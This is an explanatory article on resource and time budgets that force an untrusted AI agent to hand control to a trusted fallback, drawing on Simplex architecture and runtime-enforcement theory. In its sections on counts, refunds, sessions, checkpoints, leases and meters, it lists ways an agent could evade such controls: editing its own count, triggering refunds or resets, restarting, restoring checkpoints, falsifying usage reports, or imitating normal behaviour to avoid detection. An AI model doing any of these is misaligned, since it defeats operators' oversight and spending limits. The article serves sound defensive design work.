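# Resource and time budgets that force an untrusted AI agent to hand over control

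## What a budget trigger is and what it is made of

A budget trigger is a safety mechanism that transfers control from an AI agent to something simpler that the operator trusts once the agent has used a set amount of resources. The operator sets this limit in advance for a single run, measured in money, time, computation or number of actions. The mechanism draws on two older practices. One is the spending cap, which agents need because an unattended agent can run up a large bill. The other is the Simplex architecture from control engineering, in which a simple controller with known properties is ready to replace a complex one that nobody can fully verify.

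A budget trigger compares the time or resources an agent has used with a limit. The result is the same whether the agent is confused, hijacked or malicious, so nobody has to judge what it intends. But because the trigger checks only usage, it doesn't restrict what the agent does before it reaches the limit.

### Agents, untrusted agents and fallbacks

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose again. Many of these actions are tool calls, such as searching a database, running a program, sending an email or making a payment. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) contrasts such agents with static language models, whose outputs do not act on the world. An agent's plans change its surroundings, and those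 changes affect its next plan. Each pass through the loop also uses resources. Providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and a long run can use millions of them.

An agent is untrusted when the system around it is designed without assuming that it will behave well. It may make mistakes, be manipulated by outsiders (through a forged document, for example), or pursue aims that differ from its operator's. The label describes a design decision and does not imply a judgement about a particular model. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat the neural networks in their robots as untrustworthy "by definition" and focus on the architecture around them. In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies similarly advised organisations to assume, until evaluation methods and standards mature,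 that agents may behave unexpectedly, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

The trusted fallback is the program, controller, model or person that takes control when the agent loses it. It is usually chosen to be much less capable than the agent. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a safe controller trades capability for behaviour that engineers can analyse and predict. Emergency braking is a typical case. A fallback only has to leave things in an acceptable condition, not finish the agent's job.

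### From a proposed action to a handover

For example, an accounts agent reconciles a company's invoices. It matches each invoice against purchase orders and bank records, flags discrepancies, and can make payments. The company sets three budgets for each run: $5 of model use, 15 minutes, and 50 tool calls. The fallback is a fixed program that cannot reconcile invoices, but freezes all pending payments and passes the remaining queue to a person. The budgets are realistic in size. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which presents a formal scheme for limiting what agents consume, lists $5 and 50 calls to outside services among its example values.

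Suppose the agent has spent $4.62 so far. This running total is the count. The agent's next step is a call to the model, which could cost at most 12 cents, given the length of the input and a cap on the reply. The meter, which measures consumption and updates the count, sets aside those 12 cents as a reservation. The gate, which admits or refuses each action, compares the sum of the count and the reservation, $4.74, with the $5 budget and admits the call. The call actually costs 7 cents. This amount is its charge, and the meter updates the count to $4.69.

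The model proposes to look up a supplier's record, which will be the fiftieth tool call of the run. The gate allows it, and the tool-call count reaches its budget, which is the moment of exhaustion. The agent still has 31 cents and about four minutes left, but using up any one budget ends the run, as in Ye and Tan's scheme. The gate blocks every further action, and the agent's payment credentials stop working. The fallback program takes over the agent's authority, freezes the pending payments and sends the queue to the accounts department. The handover is the whole process, from the agent losing authority to the fallback program taking control.

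Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built most of this chain as a defence against attackers who plant oversized documents or endless error messages in an agent's path to make it waste tokens. Their agent can reach models and tools only through a gateway that the operator controls. Before each model call, the gateway reserves an upper bound *q* on the tokens the call can use. Afterwards it settles the actual consumption *c*, where 0 ≤ *c* ≤ *q*. It does not rely on the agent's report for either number. When the budget runs out, their system, unlike the one in the accounts example, suspends the interrupted subtask and may then resume it, drawing on a separate recovery pool that no retry can refill.

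A cap can also exist without a handover. In *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide one budget among several problems, once the budget runs out, the software blocks further actions that count against it but still allows bookkeeping and final submission. This is harmless in a benchmark, but an accounts agent that could still "finalise" after its last tool call might use that ability to release payments.

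The operator also cannot rely on an agent to stop just because it has been told its budget. Ye and Tan cite research in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in their prompts. Training helps. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to adapt to whatever budget remains, but acknowledges that "a strict deployment budget therefore still requires a cutoff."

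### The Simplex architecture

The idea of pairing a capable but unverified component with a simple trusted one, and switching between them, is about three decades old. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* for factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because replacing it was too risky. They recount that one plant never adopted a process improvement that had worked in a pilot, partly because the last attempt to change the control code had shut down the whole process.

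The standard protection against computer failure was to run several copies of a program that voted on each output, but this made the problem worse. An upgrade to a minority of the copies had no effect because the old majority outvoted them, and an upgrade to the majority caused the system to fail if the new version had a bug. Simplex drops the requirement that the components agree. The new controller may run the plant in its own way within agreed safety limits, and a trusted controller takes over if the plant leaves those limits. Sha and his co-authors demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a computer keeps balanced upright, and invited audience members to put bugs of their choice into the control software while it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing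 process.

The backup's guarantee depends on when it gets control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose backup controller only brakes. From speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. The switch therefore has to act while the nearest obstacle is more than 4 metres away, and a backup that takes over at 3 metres cannot guarantee that the rover will avoid a collision. Similarly, the accounts fallback can freeze a pending payment but cannot recall one that the bank has executed.

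Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". The example in Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* is very close to a budget trigger. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that they can. They run the fast program under a timer set according to its promised speed. If it does not finish in time, Bubble Sort does the sorting.

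The timer guarantees only that an answer arrives, and two other parts ensure that the answer is right. A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but never add, delete or alter one, and a check confirms that the finished list is in order. A budget trigger on its own is the timer without those two parts. It has no equivalent of the rule against altering items, so an accounts agent can do damage within its budget that remains when the fallback takes over.

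Runtime assurance, the wider engineering field that grew up around Simplex, now applies the pattern to AI. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. A learned controller may propose any action, but its power to act stays conditional. Operators should also be able to replace the model without redoing the safety argument, because the argument depends on the gate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this the promise of the architecture, but warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions this promise depends on.

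### Three grounds for switching

In classical Simplex, the switch reacts to the state of the controlled system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the F-16 went into a dive. The aircraft's automatic collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without detecting that the pilot was unconscious, but it needed the aircraft's position and motion, a map of the terrain, and a prediction of the aircraft's recovery path.

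Someone must define danger in terms the switch can measure, which is hard for office work. A rule such as "no more than $10,000 in unconfirmed payments" is easy to check, but a ledger can satisfy it and still be full of wrong entries. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of such methods to language-model agents as an open question, because the older methods were designed for hardware faults and explicit logic errors, while these agents fail by deviating in their reasoning and disregarding protocol.

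A switch can also react to signs that the agent itself is behaving oddly. The 1995 design included an optional check that compared the new controller's outputs with a reference controller's and used a break in their usual correlation as a diagnostic. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a switching rule that depends on an uncertainty monitor. For neural networks, Nesti and colleagues list detectors of unfamiliar inputs and adversarial attacks as candidates, though they left them out of their own system.

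All of these need a standard of normal behaviour, and all can err by missing a bad agent, which leaves it in control, or by raising false alarms, which make users lose patience. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the F-16 system off. An agent with its own aims makes detection harder because it can learn what normal behaviour looks like and imitate it.

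A trigger based on cumulative consumption requires much less knowledge, because the switch needs only a trustworthy meter, a budget and a comparison. Sha and his co-authors also suggested this for programs that "burn more CPU cycles than expected", where the system can count the cycles and compare the count with an expected value. They offered it as protection against timing faults, and it is just as limited in an AI agent. If the accounts agent pays a forged invoice on its third tool call, the meter records three calls and a few cents, and the switch doesn't trigger. Yet an honest agent with an unusually long queue still loses control at its fiftieth call. In physical machines, the grounds for switching can overlap. When a drone turns for home on low battery, the remaining charge is both a record of consumption and part of the machine's state.

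A trigger can combine these grounds. In Chen and colleagues' system, either an exhausted budget or a strong enough anomaly suspends ordinary execution, so the budget still limits token use when the anomaly detector misses an attack.

### Budgets and watchdog timers

A watchdog timer also takes control away when a number reaches its limit, but it measures the time since the component it supervises last signaled that it was running. Each signal restarts the timer, which fires only if a set interval passes without another. Hobbs and colleagues mention a check of this kind, for missing "heartbeat" signals, among the ways a safety system can monitor its own parts.

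If the accounts agent has a 60-second watchdog that restarts at every tool call, and the agent gets stuck repeating the same failed lookup every ten seconds, the watchdog never fires. The budget of 50 tool calls ends the run after 500 seconds. Ye and Tan recount a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. A watchdog that restarted at each message would have let them continue. Restarting the watchdog only after real progress, such as a closed invoice, would make it stricter, but something trustworthy would then have to decide what counts as progress.

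A cumulative budget does not restart. Ye and Tan track the most depleted budget with a single figure, the largest fraction used so far. After six minutes, 20 tool calls and $3.50, the accounts agent has used 40 percent of its time, 40 percent of its calls and 70 percent of its money, so the figure is 70 percent. The figure cannot fall, because consumption only accumulates. An untrusted agent can hold off a simple watchdog indefinitely by continuing to send the signal, but each charged action uses up more of its budget.

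A watchdog still works better than a time budget for a plain hang. If the accounts agent freezes two minutes into its run, a 60-second watchdog can start the handover by the third minute, while the time budget would leave the payments unattended until the fifteenth.

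## Which budget rules can be enforced, and why the count must never fall

A budget trigger can only stop the agent, so whether it can enforce a rule depends on the rule. For example, a gate can guarantee that the accounts agent makes at most 50 tool calls, but not that it finishes within 15 minutes. Research on computer security explains why.

### What stopping a program can achieve

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

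A monitor that can only stop a program is limited in the rules it can enforce. It has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program could have produced. A run that breaks the rule must do so at a definite point, after a finite number of steps. No later step may undo the violation, because the program might stop before it made the repair. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which informally require that some particular bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

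One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because a monitor has no way to stop someone from doing nothing.

A spending cap is a safety property: the violation is the action that takes total spending above the budget, and no later action can undo it. Monitors that work side by side enforce all their rules at once, so the accounts agent's limits on money, time and calls can each have a separate gate. However, Schneider required that the program be unable to write to the monitor's memory, so the agent must not be able to edit the file that holds its count, or it would effectively have no budget.

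### Events that a monitor can only watch

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation is easy to identify, since it happens the moment the wait exceeds the limit. But the monitor cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing even after the monitor stops the program. If the rule counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

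Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built a general theory on this distinction. They divide events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Two rules illustrate the difference:

- The login rule: after a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The delivery rule: a delivery must follow every request within three time units, unless the system stops in the meantime.

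In both cases the monitor receives a tick whenever a time unit passes. It can prevent logins, but it can only observe ticks and failures.

The monitor can enforce the login rule because only a login could break it, and the monitor can block every login. When the monitor observes a failure, it blocks all logins, counts the ticks, and allows logins again once enough time has passed.

The delivery rule is not enforceable. Suppose the monitor has observed a request followed by three ticks. The run still complies, because the delivery could arrive before the next tick. If the monitor stops the system now, it ends a compliant run, which Basin and colleagues do not allow. If it waits, the next event may be the fourth tick, which breaks the rule and which no monitor can block.

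Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but a violation is completed by a login in one case and by a tick in the other. Basin and colleagues therefore tightened the definition of safety to require that every violation occur at an event the monitor could have prevented. They proved that a rule is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold: the rule meets this stricter definition, a program can always determine whether the run so far can still comply, and a run with no events complies. For rules written as finite-state machines, software can test enforceability, although the test can take a great deal of computation in the worst case.

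Which events a monitor can prevent depends on how engineers have connected it to the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) makes this point when it applies the theory to data protection law. Alglave and Cousot make the same distinction for AI agents in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026). A safeguard may suppress events that the system controls, but it does not control users' actions or changes in the environment.

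### Stopping rules and deadlines

In the accounts example, the gate can prevent the next model call, tool call or payment order. It can observe but not prevent the passage of time, the arrival of a new invoice, or the bank's execution of a payment order already sent.

"No action after exhaustion" has the same structure as the login rule: once an event occurs, such as the end of the fifteenth minute, the gate refuses every action. This works for a time budget even though nobody can stop the clock, because the rule restricts what the agent does afterwards. The gate can guarantee that no action starts after minute 15, but it can't guarantee that none is still running then unless it can interrupt every kind of action, including a transfer that a bank is already processing, which it cannot.

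The rule "the agent finishes by minute 15" has the same structure as the delivery rule. At 14 minutes and 59 seconds the agent may still finish, but the gate can only stop it, which would make finishing impossible.

The rule "The agent leaves things safe by minute 15" fails for a similar reason, and stopping the agent can even cause the harm. If the agent has debited one account in the ledger but not yet credited the other, a gate that stops it leaves the books out of balance, and another component has to correct them.

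*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) extended the theory to monitors that can also insert actions. It sorts actions into those a monitor can both block and insert, only block, only insert, or only observe. Sending an email falls in the block-only group, because a monitor can hold back the agent's message but could not have written it. Delays are insert-only, since a monitor can add a delay but cannot remove one that has occurred.

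A trusted fallback lets the system insert actions. Suppose the accounts fallback can freeze all pending payments within 30 seconds, whatever state the agent has left behind. If the gate stops the agent at 14 minutes 30 seconds, the system can guarantee that the payments are frozen by minute 15. The agent has half a minute less to finish, and the guarantee holds only if the fallback always freezes the payments within 30 seconds. The system still cannot guarantee that the invoices are reconciled on time, because the fallback cannot reconcile them.

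### The bound on the number of actions

A gate that enforces a cap needs a precise rule for admitting actions. Let *n* be the count, *B* the budget, and *c* the charge for the proposed action, or an upper limit on that charge if the exact figure is not yet known. The gate admits the action only if

*n* + *c* ≤ *B*

and the meter then raises the count by the charge. Suppose that the count starts at zero and never falls, and that every action has a charge of at least *d*, where *d* is greater than zero. After *k* actions the count is at least *kd*. The admission rule has also kept the count at or below *B*. Therefore *kd* ≤ *B*, which means that the agent can take at most *B*/*d* actions.

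With a budget of $5 and a minimum charge of $0.002 per action, the agent can take at most 2,500 actions. The gate would refuse the next one because it would bring the count to $5.002. If actions cost 5 cents on average, the agent can take 100. The simplest case is a budget of 50 tool calls, where each call adds one to the count.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent, only that the bookkeeping meets these conditions.

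The bound does not limit how long the run lasts. The accounts agent could stop proposing actions at $4.90 and sit idle with working payment credentials, and the money budget would never start a handover. A time budget would, because minutes count against the agent whether or not it acts. The deadline was unenforceable because nobody can stop the clock, but for the same reason the agent cannot avoid a handover by sitting idle.

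### How free actions break the proof

If some actions use none of the budget, then *d* is zero and the inequality *kd* ≤ *B* holds for any number of actions. The agent can take any number of these actions without changing the count.

An ordinary choice of what to measure can leave some actions free. Suppose the company charges the accounts agent only for model use, and a single reply from the model can request multiple tool calls. A reply that costs 7 cents might then change one ledger entry or a hundred. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library that controls which tools an agent may use at each stage of a task, charges for every tool call as well as for the model's tokens. It also turns off simultaneous tool calls, so that each call reflects what the previous one changed. Even with a charge per call, the meter records only one action when a call runs a script that sends a thousand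 emails.

Every charge must be at least some fixed amount above zero. If charges only had to be greater than zero, they could be $2.50, $1.25, $0.625 and so on, each half the one before. The total would never reach $5, so an agent with a $5 budget could go on forever.

Real prices do not shrink like this, but rounding can have a worse effect. A meter that rounds to the nearest cent records a $0.002 charge as zero, which removes the limit of 2,500 actions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) expresses all budgets as whole numbers of a fixed unit. If the meter also rounds up, every action with a positive price costs at least one unit. For actions with no price, the operator can set a minimum charge or add a second budget that counts actions.

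### What makes the count fall or start again

Operators sometimes have good reasons to refund part of an agent's budget or add to it. If *T* is the total amount refunded or added during the run, the agent can take at most (*B* + *T*)/*d* actions. One top-up of $5 would raise the limit in the example from 2,500 to 5,000. The limit holds as long as somebody other than the agent controls *T*. If the agent can trigger even one kind of refund or reset at will, both *T* and the number of actions are unlimited.

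Refunds are risky because they can allow overspending even when the bookkeeping looks correct. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, which a coordinator divides equally between workers A and B. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request but gets no reply. After a while the control software assumes A has failed and returns A's share to the coordinator, which passes it to B. B makes another payment, and then A's original request goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although each division of the budget added up correctly.

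Waiting longer before the refund does not solve this, because whenever the software gives up, a request that never arrived looks the same as one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang therefore count the maximum charge against the budget until the receiving service proves what happened. The service can either confirm the payment and its cost, or certify that it never accepted the request and never will. The agent's word is not enough. Without proof from the service, the system never refunds the amount, however much time passes. The system must store the reservation, with a unique identifier, before the request goes out, and must keep that record.

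*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an operating layer for agents that follows a similar policy. The layer releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement. Unresolved reservations carry over when the system recovers from a failure. The drawback is that a missing reply can tie up part of the budget even when no money has moved.

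The count should record gross spending, so that refunds from sellers don't restore the budget. Suppose the company also caps the accounts agent's payments at $1,000, and the agent buys a $400 subscription and cancels it. The refund restores the bank balance, but the agent has still taken two actions. Zhu and Wang similarly treat a transaction that reverses an earlier one as a further action, with its own authorisation and entry in the accounts. If the budget covered net spending, the agent could buy and cancel indefinitely, and a supplier working with an attacker could refill the budget by returning each payment.

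Topping up the budget has the same effect on the bound as lowering the count. The agent may request a top-up, but whoever set the original budget has to approve it through a channel the agent cannot write to. Each approval needs a unique number and a permanent record so that the gate applies it only once, even if the message arrives twice. Automatic top-ups that add $5 whenever the balance runs low amount to an unlimited budget unless the operator limits their number.

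Opening a new session can reset the count unintentionally. If the count belongs to a session and the agent can open another, the agent gets a fresh $5 each time. The count should belong to the task, under an identifier the agent cannot choose, and the total across all sessions must be kept when any one of them closes. The identity of the running process is a poor identifier because, as Zhu and Wang note, a retry may recreate a worker under a new identity. Only the operator, or scheduling software the operator controls, should be able to declare a new task. A daily allowance resets the count deliberately, so $5 a day permits 2,500 actions every day, with no separate limit for the year unless a second budget sets one.

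A restart after a crash has the same effect if the count exists only in the computer's memory. An accounts agent that crashes after 40 of its 50 tool calls and starts again from zero can make 90 calls in all. If the agent or an outsider can cause crashes, there is no limit on the total. Restarts can be automatic if the new process loads the old count from storage the agent cannot change. It is safer for the gate to save the new count before the action, because a crash between the two then at worst counts an action that never ran, whereas saving afterwards could leave a completed action uncounted. Zhu and Wang save the count first, and their budget limit held in tests that deliberately crashed the processes involved.

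Checkpoints are saved states that an operator can restore after an agent goes wrong. If the saved state includes the count, the restored agent gets back all the budget it has used since the checkpoint, while its effects on the outside world remain. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent repeated a completed action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. An operator may restore the agent's memory, but nobody should be able to restore its budget along with it, so the count and the list of approvals the agent has already used must be kept outside the checkpoint, with the services that enforce them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, takes the same view of rollback in general and suggests that the problem has had little attention, since only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any rollback mechanism.

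A lease gives the agent authority until a set time, unless someone entitled to extend it does so. If the agent can send the renewal itself, the lease is no stronger than a simple watchdog timer. The renewal therefore has to come from the operator, or from a monitor whose messages the agent cannot forge. It should also carry the old count forward, unless the operator intends to top up the budget.

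The system must keep a record of the latest lease's number through a renewal. Zhu and Wang number successive grants of authority this way, and services refuse new requests that carry an old number. A service may still complete a request it accepted before the number changed, so the charge for that request stays on record.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Many agents pass parts of their work to sub-agents, which puts several spenders under one budget. If the parent agent has a budget *B*, consumes *c* itself, and gives its sub-agents shares *b*₁ to *b*ₘ, the division has to satisfy

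*c* + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₘ ≤ *B*.

With a budget of 50 tool calls, for example, the parent could keep 10 and give three sub-agents 20, 15 and 5. The parent's own calls are easy to forget, but if it gives away all 50 and then makes 50 of its own, the total doubles.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this condition is enough even when sub-agents have sub-agents of their own. A sub-agent that delegates nothing stays within its share. If all of a parent's sub-agents stay within their shares, the parent and all the agents below it together consume at most *c* plus the sum of the shares, which is no more than *B*. The same argument applies at each level up to the top. Retries draw on the parent's existing budget, so they do not affect the result. Software can check the whole plan in a single pass before the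 first model call.

Ye and Tan express the goal as a conservation law in which the agents' combined use of each resource must not exceed the system's budget, whether they work in sequence or in parallel. They suggest reserving 10 to 15 percent of the budget for coordination and unexpected needs. The rest can be divided among the agents equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of their tasks, or according to their requests, with a cap on each request. With 100,000 tokens, a 10 percent reserve and difficulties in the ratio 3:2:1, three agents would receive 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens.

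When an agent finishes early, its unused tokens return to a common pool. This is safe only after the agent has lost the authority to spend them. Otherwise, that agent and another one drawing from the pool could both spend the same tokens, as in Zhu and Wang's example of the three payments.

When an agent divides its budget, each share must be non-negative, and the shares must add up to the original. Concordat subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's when the parent hands over work, so that they cannot both spend it. But version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10 tool calls could give a child −20 and have 10 − (−20) = 30 calls to make itself, even though the shares still added up to 10. Sikaroudi fixed this in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. A child also may not have an unlimited allowance of anything that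 is limited for its parent.

Requiring amounts to be finite also rules out "not a number", a special value that many programming languages use for the result of an undefined calculation. Testing whether this value is larger than another always returns "false", so if the count became "not a number", a gate that refuses actions only when the count is larger than the budget would refuse nothing.

Budgets also differ from permissions, which an operator can copy without much harm. Two sub-agents that both receive permission to read invoices can do nothing the parent could not, but if both receive the right to spend the last dollar, they can spend two. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and presents a library in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. A program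 can still lose a share of its budget by accident, but then it only spends less than it could have. Khan found that a carefully written ordinary counter kept to the limit just as well, even with several sub-agents checking it at once, so the compiler's advantage is that it catches these mistakes when the code is written carelessly.

Shares can also multiply when branches of work merge. Suppose two sub-agents hold references to the same ten calls, and both pass their results to a reviewing agent. If the reviewer adds the two shares together, it has twenty calls. Zhu and Wang prevent this by treating each unit of the budget as a separate item with one owner and rejecting any merger in which the same unit appears twice.

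*Agent libOS* instead counts each action against the agent that performs it and every agent above it. If the gate checks all of these counts before admitting an action, the parent's budget limits the whole group, even when the sub-agents' shares add up to more than the parent has. Sub-agents can then use whatever the others leave, but one of them can use up the parent's budget before the others start.

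### Experiments with agent contracts

Ye and Tan tested their scheme in four experiments. The largest saving came in a programming task with 70 problems, in which one agent wrote code and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on their usage, and once without a token limit and with up to six rounds.

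The budgeted pairs used 3,461 tokens on average, 90 percent fewer than the 34,606 used by the others. They solved 37 of the 70 problems (52.9 percent), while the others solved 42 (60 percent). This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in the number solved.

The saving is also weak evidence for the gate. Average use was about 7 percent of the token budget, so the cap can rarely have stopped an agent. The lower limit on rounds and telling the agents about their budget are more likely explanations, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

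Two smaller experiments also changed several things at once. In 24 crisis communication tasks, agents with a quality target and a limit on revisions used 23 percent fewer tokens at similar quality. One agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything. In 50 logic puzzles, a model with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70 percent and ran out of time on 26 percent. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86 percent and ran out of time on 10 percent.

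Ye and Tan tested the conservation law on a chain of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. They ran the chain on 50 topics with a total budget of 100,000 tokens, a separate share for each agent, and limits on individual tools, such as six web searches for the researcher. They also ran it without limits for comparison. Report quality varied much less with budgets, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points instead of 9.07, but one very bad run without limits accounted for most of that difference.

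Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law in any of the 50 runs, meaning that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total budget. Consumption could still exceed the budget. In one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, because the monitor received each model call's token count only after the call ended. If the other two agents had used all the remaining 60,000 tokens, the group would have consumed 116,000 tokens on a budget of 100,000.

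## Who measures the agent's consumption, and whether the agent can distort it

Ye and Tan's monitor compared the token counts it received with each agent's share. If those counts had been too low, the monitor would have let the agents continue and reported no violation. The bound of *B*/*d* actions has the same weakness because it limits only the consumption that the meter records. How well it limits real consumption depends on where the operator puts the meter and what it measures.

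### Four places for the meter

The operator can get consumption figures from the agent itself, from the framework process that runs it, from a gateway or provider outside that process, or from separate hardware. A meter farther from the agent is harder to falsify but records less detail about what the agent did.

An agent's own report can cover anything in its context, but the agent can falsify it by writing a different number. Honest agents also misreport time, because a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long their just-completed tasks had taken. With timestamps in view, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps or other time cues, it was off by a factor of 5.38, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were off by about 2.6.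 A tool that gave the elapsed time made the estimates almost exact. The accurate reports depended on clock readings, which the operator could take directly. Advance estimates are also poor. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models expected agentic tasks to take five to ten times longer than they did.

The framework is the program that runs the agent's loop and passes its requests to models and tools. It can record every request it passes on and which sub-agent made the request. It doesn't record what a tool does internally or requests that a script sends directly to an outside service. To falsify the framework's records, the agent needs write access to the framework's memory, files or settings. It may have this access by default if it can run commands under the framework's user account.

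*Agent libOS* keeps its counters in the host software. It lists what the operator has to trust, including the runtime, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system and the human operator. The list excludes model output and code the agent writes. An administrator with direct access to the database could still alter the records, so the agent must never obtain an administrator's credentials.

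A framework can also miscount without interference from the agent. Microsoft found such a bug in TokenOps, its tool for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a run with a $2 cap, but each ran in its own process with its own counter. Both counters started at zero, so the agents could have spent $4 between them while passing every check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to one shared ledger.

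A gateway is a separate service that relays the agent's calls to models or tools and can count them. If it runs on a machine the agent cannot log in to, the agent would have to break into it or steal its operator's credentials to change the count. The provider's own usage records are even harder for the agent to alter. But Microsoft points out that most gateways count requests by API key, the secret code that identifies a customer, and don't record which requests belong to the same run. Runs that share a key are therefore counted together, while the usage of a run with several keys is split across several counts.

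Microsoft attaches a run identifier to every call. With an untrusted agent, the operator's software must attach it, or the agent could attribute its calls to another run. Issuing a new key for each run separates the counts more simply. Providers can also enforce caps, which Khan notes client software cannot bypass, but one provider's cap cannot cover spending at another. Neither a model gateway nor a provider records what the agent does on its own machine, such as deleting files.

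Separate hardware, such as an electricity meter at the socket or a small controller with its own clock, can measure consumption without relying on any software the agent can reach. Falsifying the reading would take physical access, a person willing to help, or control of the device's own software, so a "smart" socket that accepts commands over the office network loses much of this advantage. Such hardware measures time and energy well, but it cannot distinguish one program from another, count tool calls, or detect work done on other machines. For example, an agent on a laptop can use a model running in a data centre while the laptop's power consumption barely changes.

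### Clocks and working time

Time is harder to measure than it looks because a computer has several clocks. The calendar clock gives the date and time of day. Administrators can set it, and computers regularly adjust it to match time servers. Suppose the accounts agent starts at 10:00 with a budget of 15 minutes, and at 10:14 something sets the clock back an hour. A meter that stops the agent when the clock reaches 10:15 will let it run for another 61 minutes.

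A monotonic clock, which counts up from an arbitrary starting point, is the right clock for a time budget because it cannot be set back. It resets when the computer restarts, so the meter has to save the elapsed time. On Linux, the standard monotonic clock also stops while the machine is asleep, but the boot-time clock keeps counting. If the fallback has to act within 15 real minutes, the operator needs the boot-time clock.

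Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use a sound arrangement in their experiments. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment on the machine. A supervising process outside the container starts a monotonic timer when it delivers the task and stops the timer when the session ends. The agent can check the time inside the container, but it cannot see or change the time that the supervising process records.

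Elapsed time also depends on things the agent does not control. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, cites results from an earlier benchmark in which time passed while the model generated text. When the researchers removed that delay, one model's score on time-sensitive tasks rose from 0 to 34.4 percent. An agent with 15 minutes can therefore do much less on a busy server than on a fast one.

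*CoworkerBench* uses a simulated clock that advances only when the agent makes a call, and it explicitly counts thinking as consumption. This makes the test fair because the result doesn't depend on server speed. The clock would fail as a safety budget, though, because an idle agent would never use it up.

Working time is a compromise that excludes waiting. It seems unreasonable for the accounts agent to use up its 15 minutes waiting for a manager to return from lunch and approve a payment. But an agent could run a long job in the background and have that time excluded as waiting. The meter should therefore pause only when the gate is holding the agent back and none of the agent's programs are running. A second budget for elapsed time, which never pauses, guards against mistakes in this rule.

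### Tokens, processor time and child processes

A token count combines tokens with different prices. Ye and Tan separate input, reasoning and output tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, also separate cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and charges less for. Some providers bill for reasoning they do not show, so an outside meter cannot count it independently. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a token budget has to name the model.

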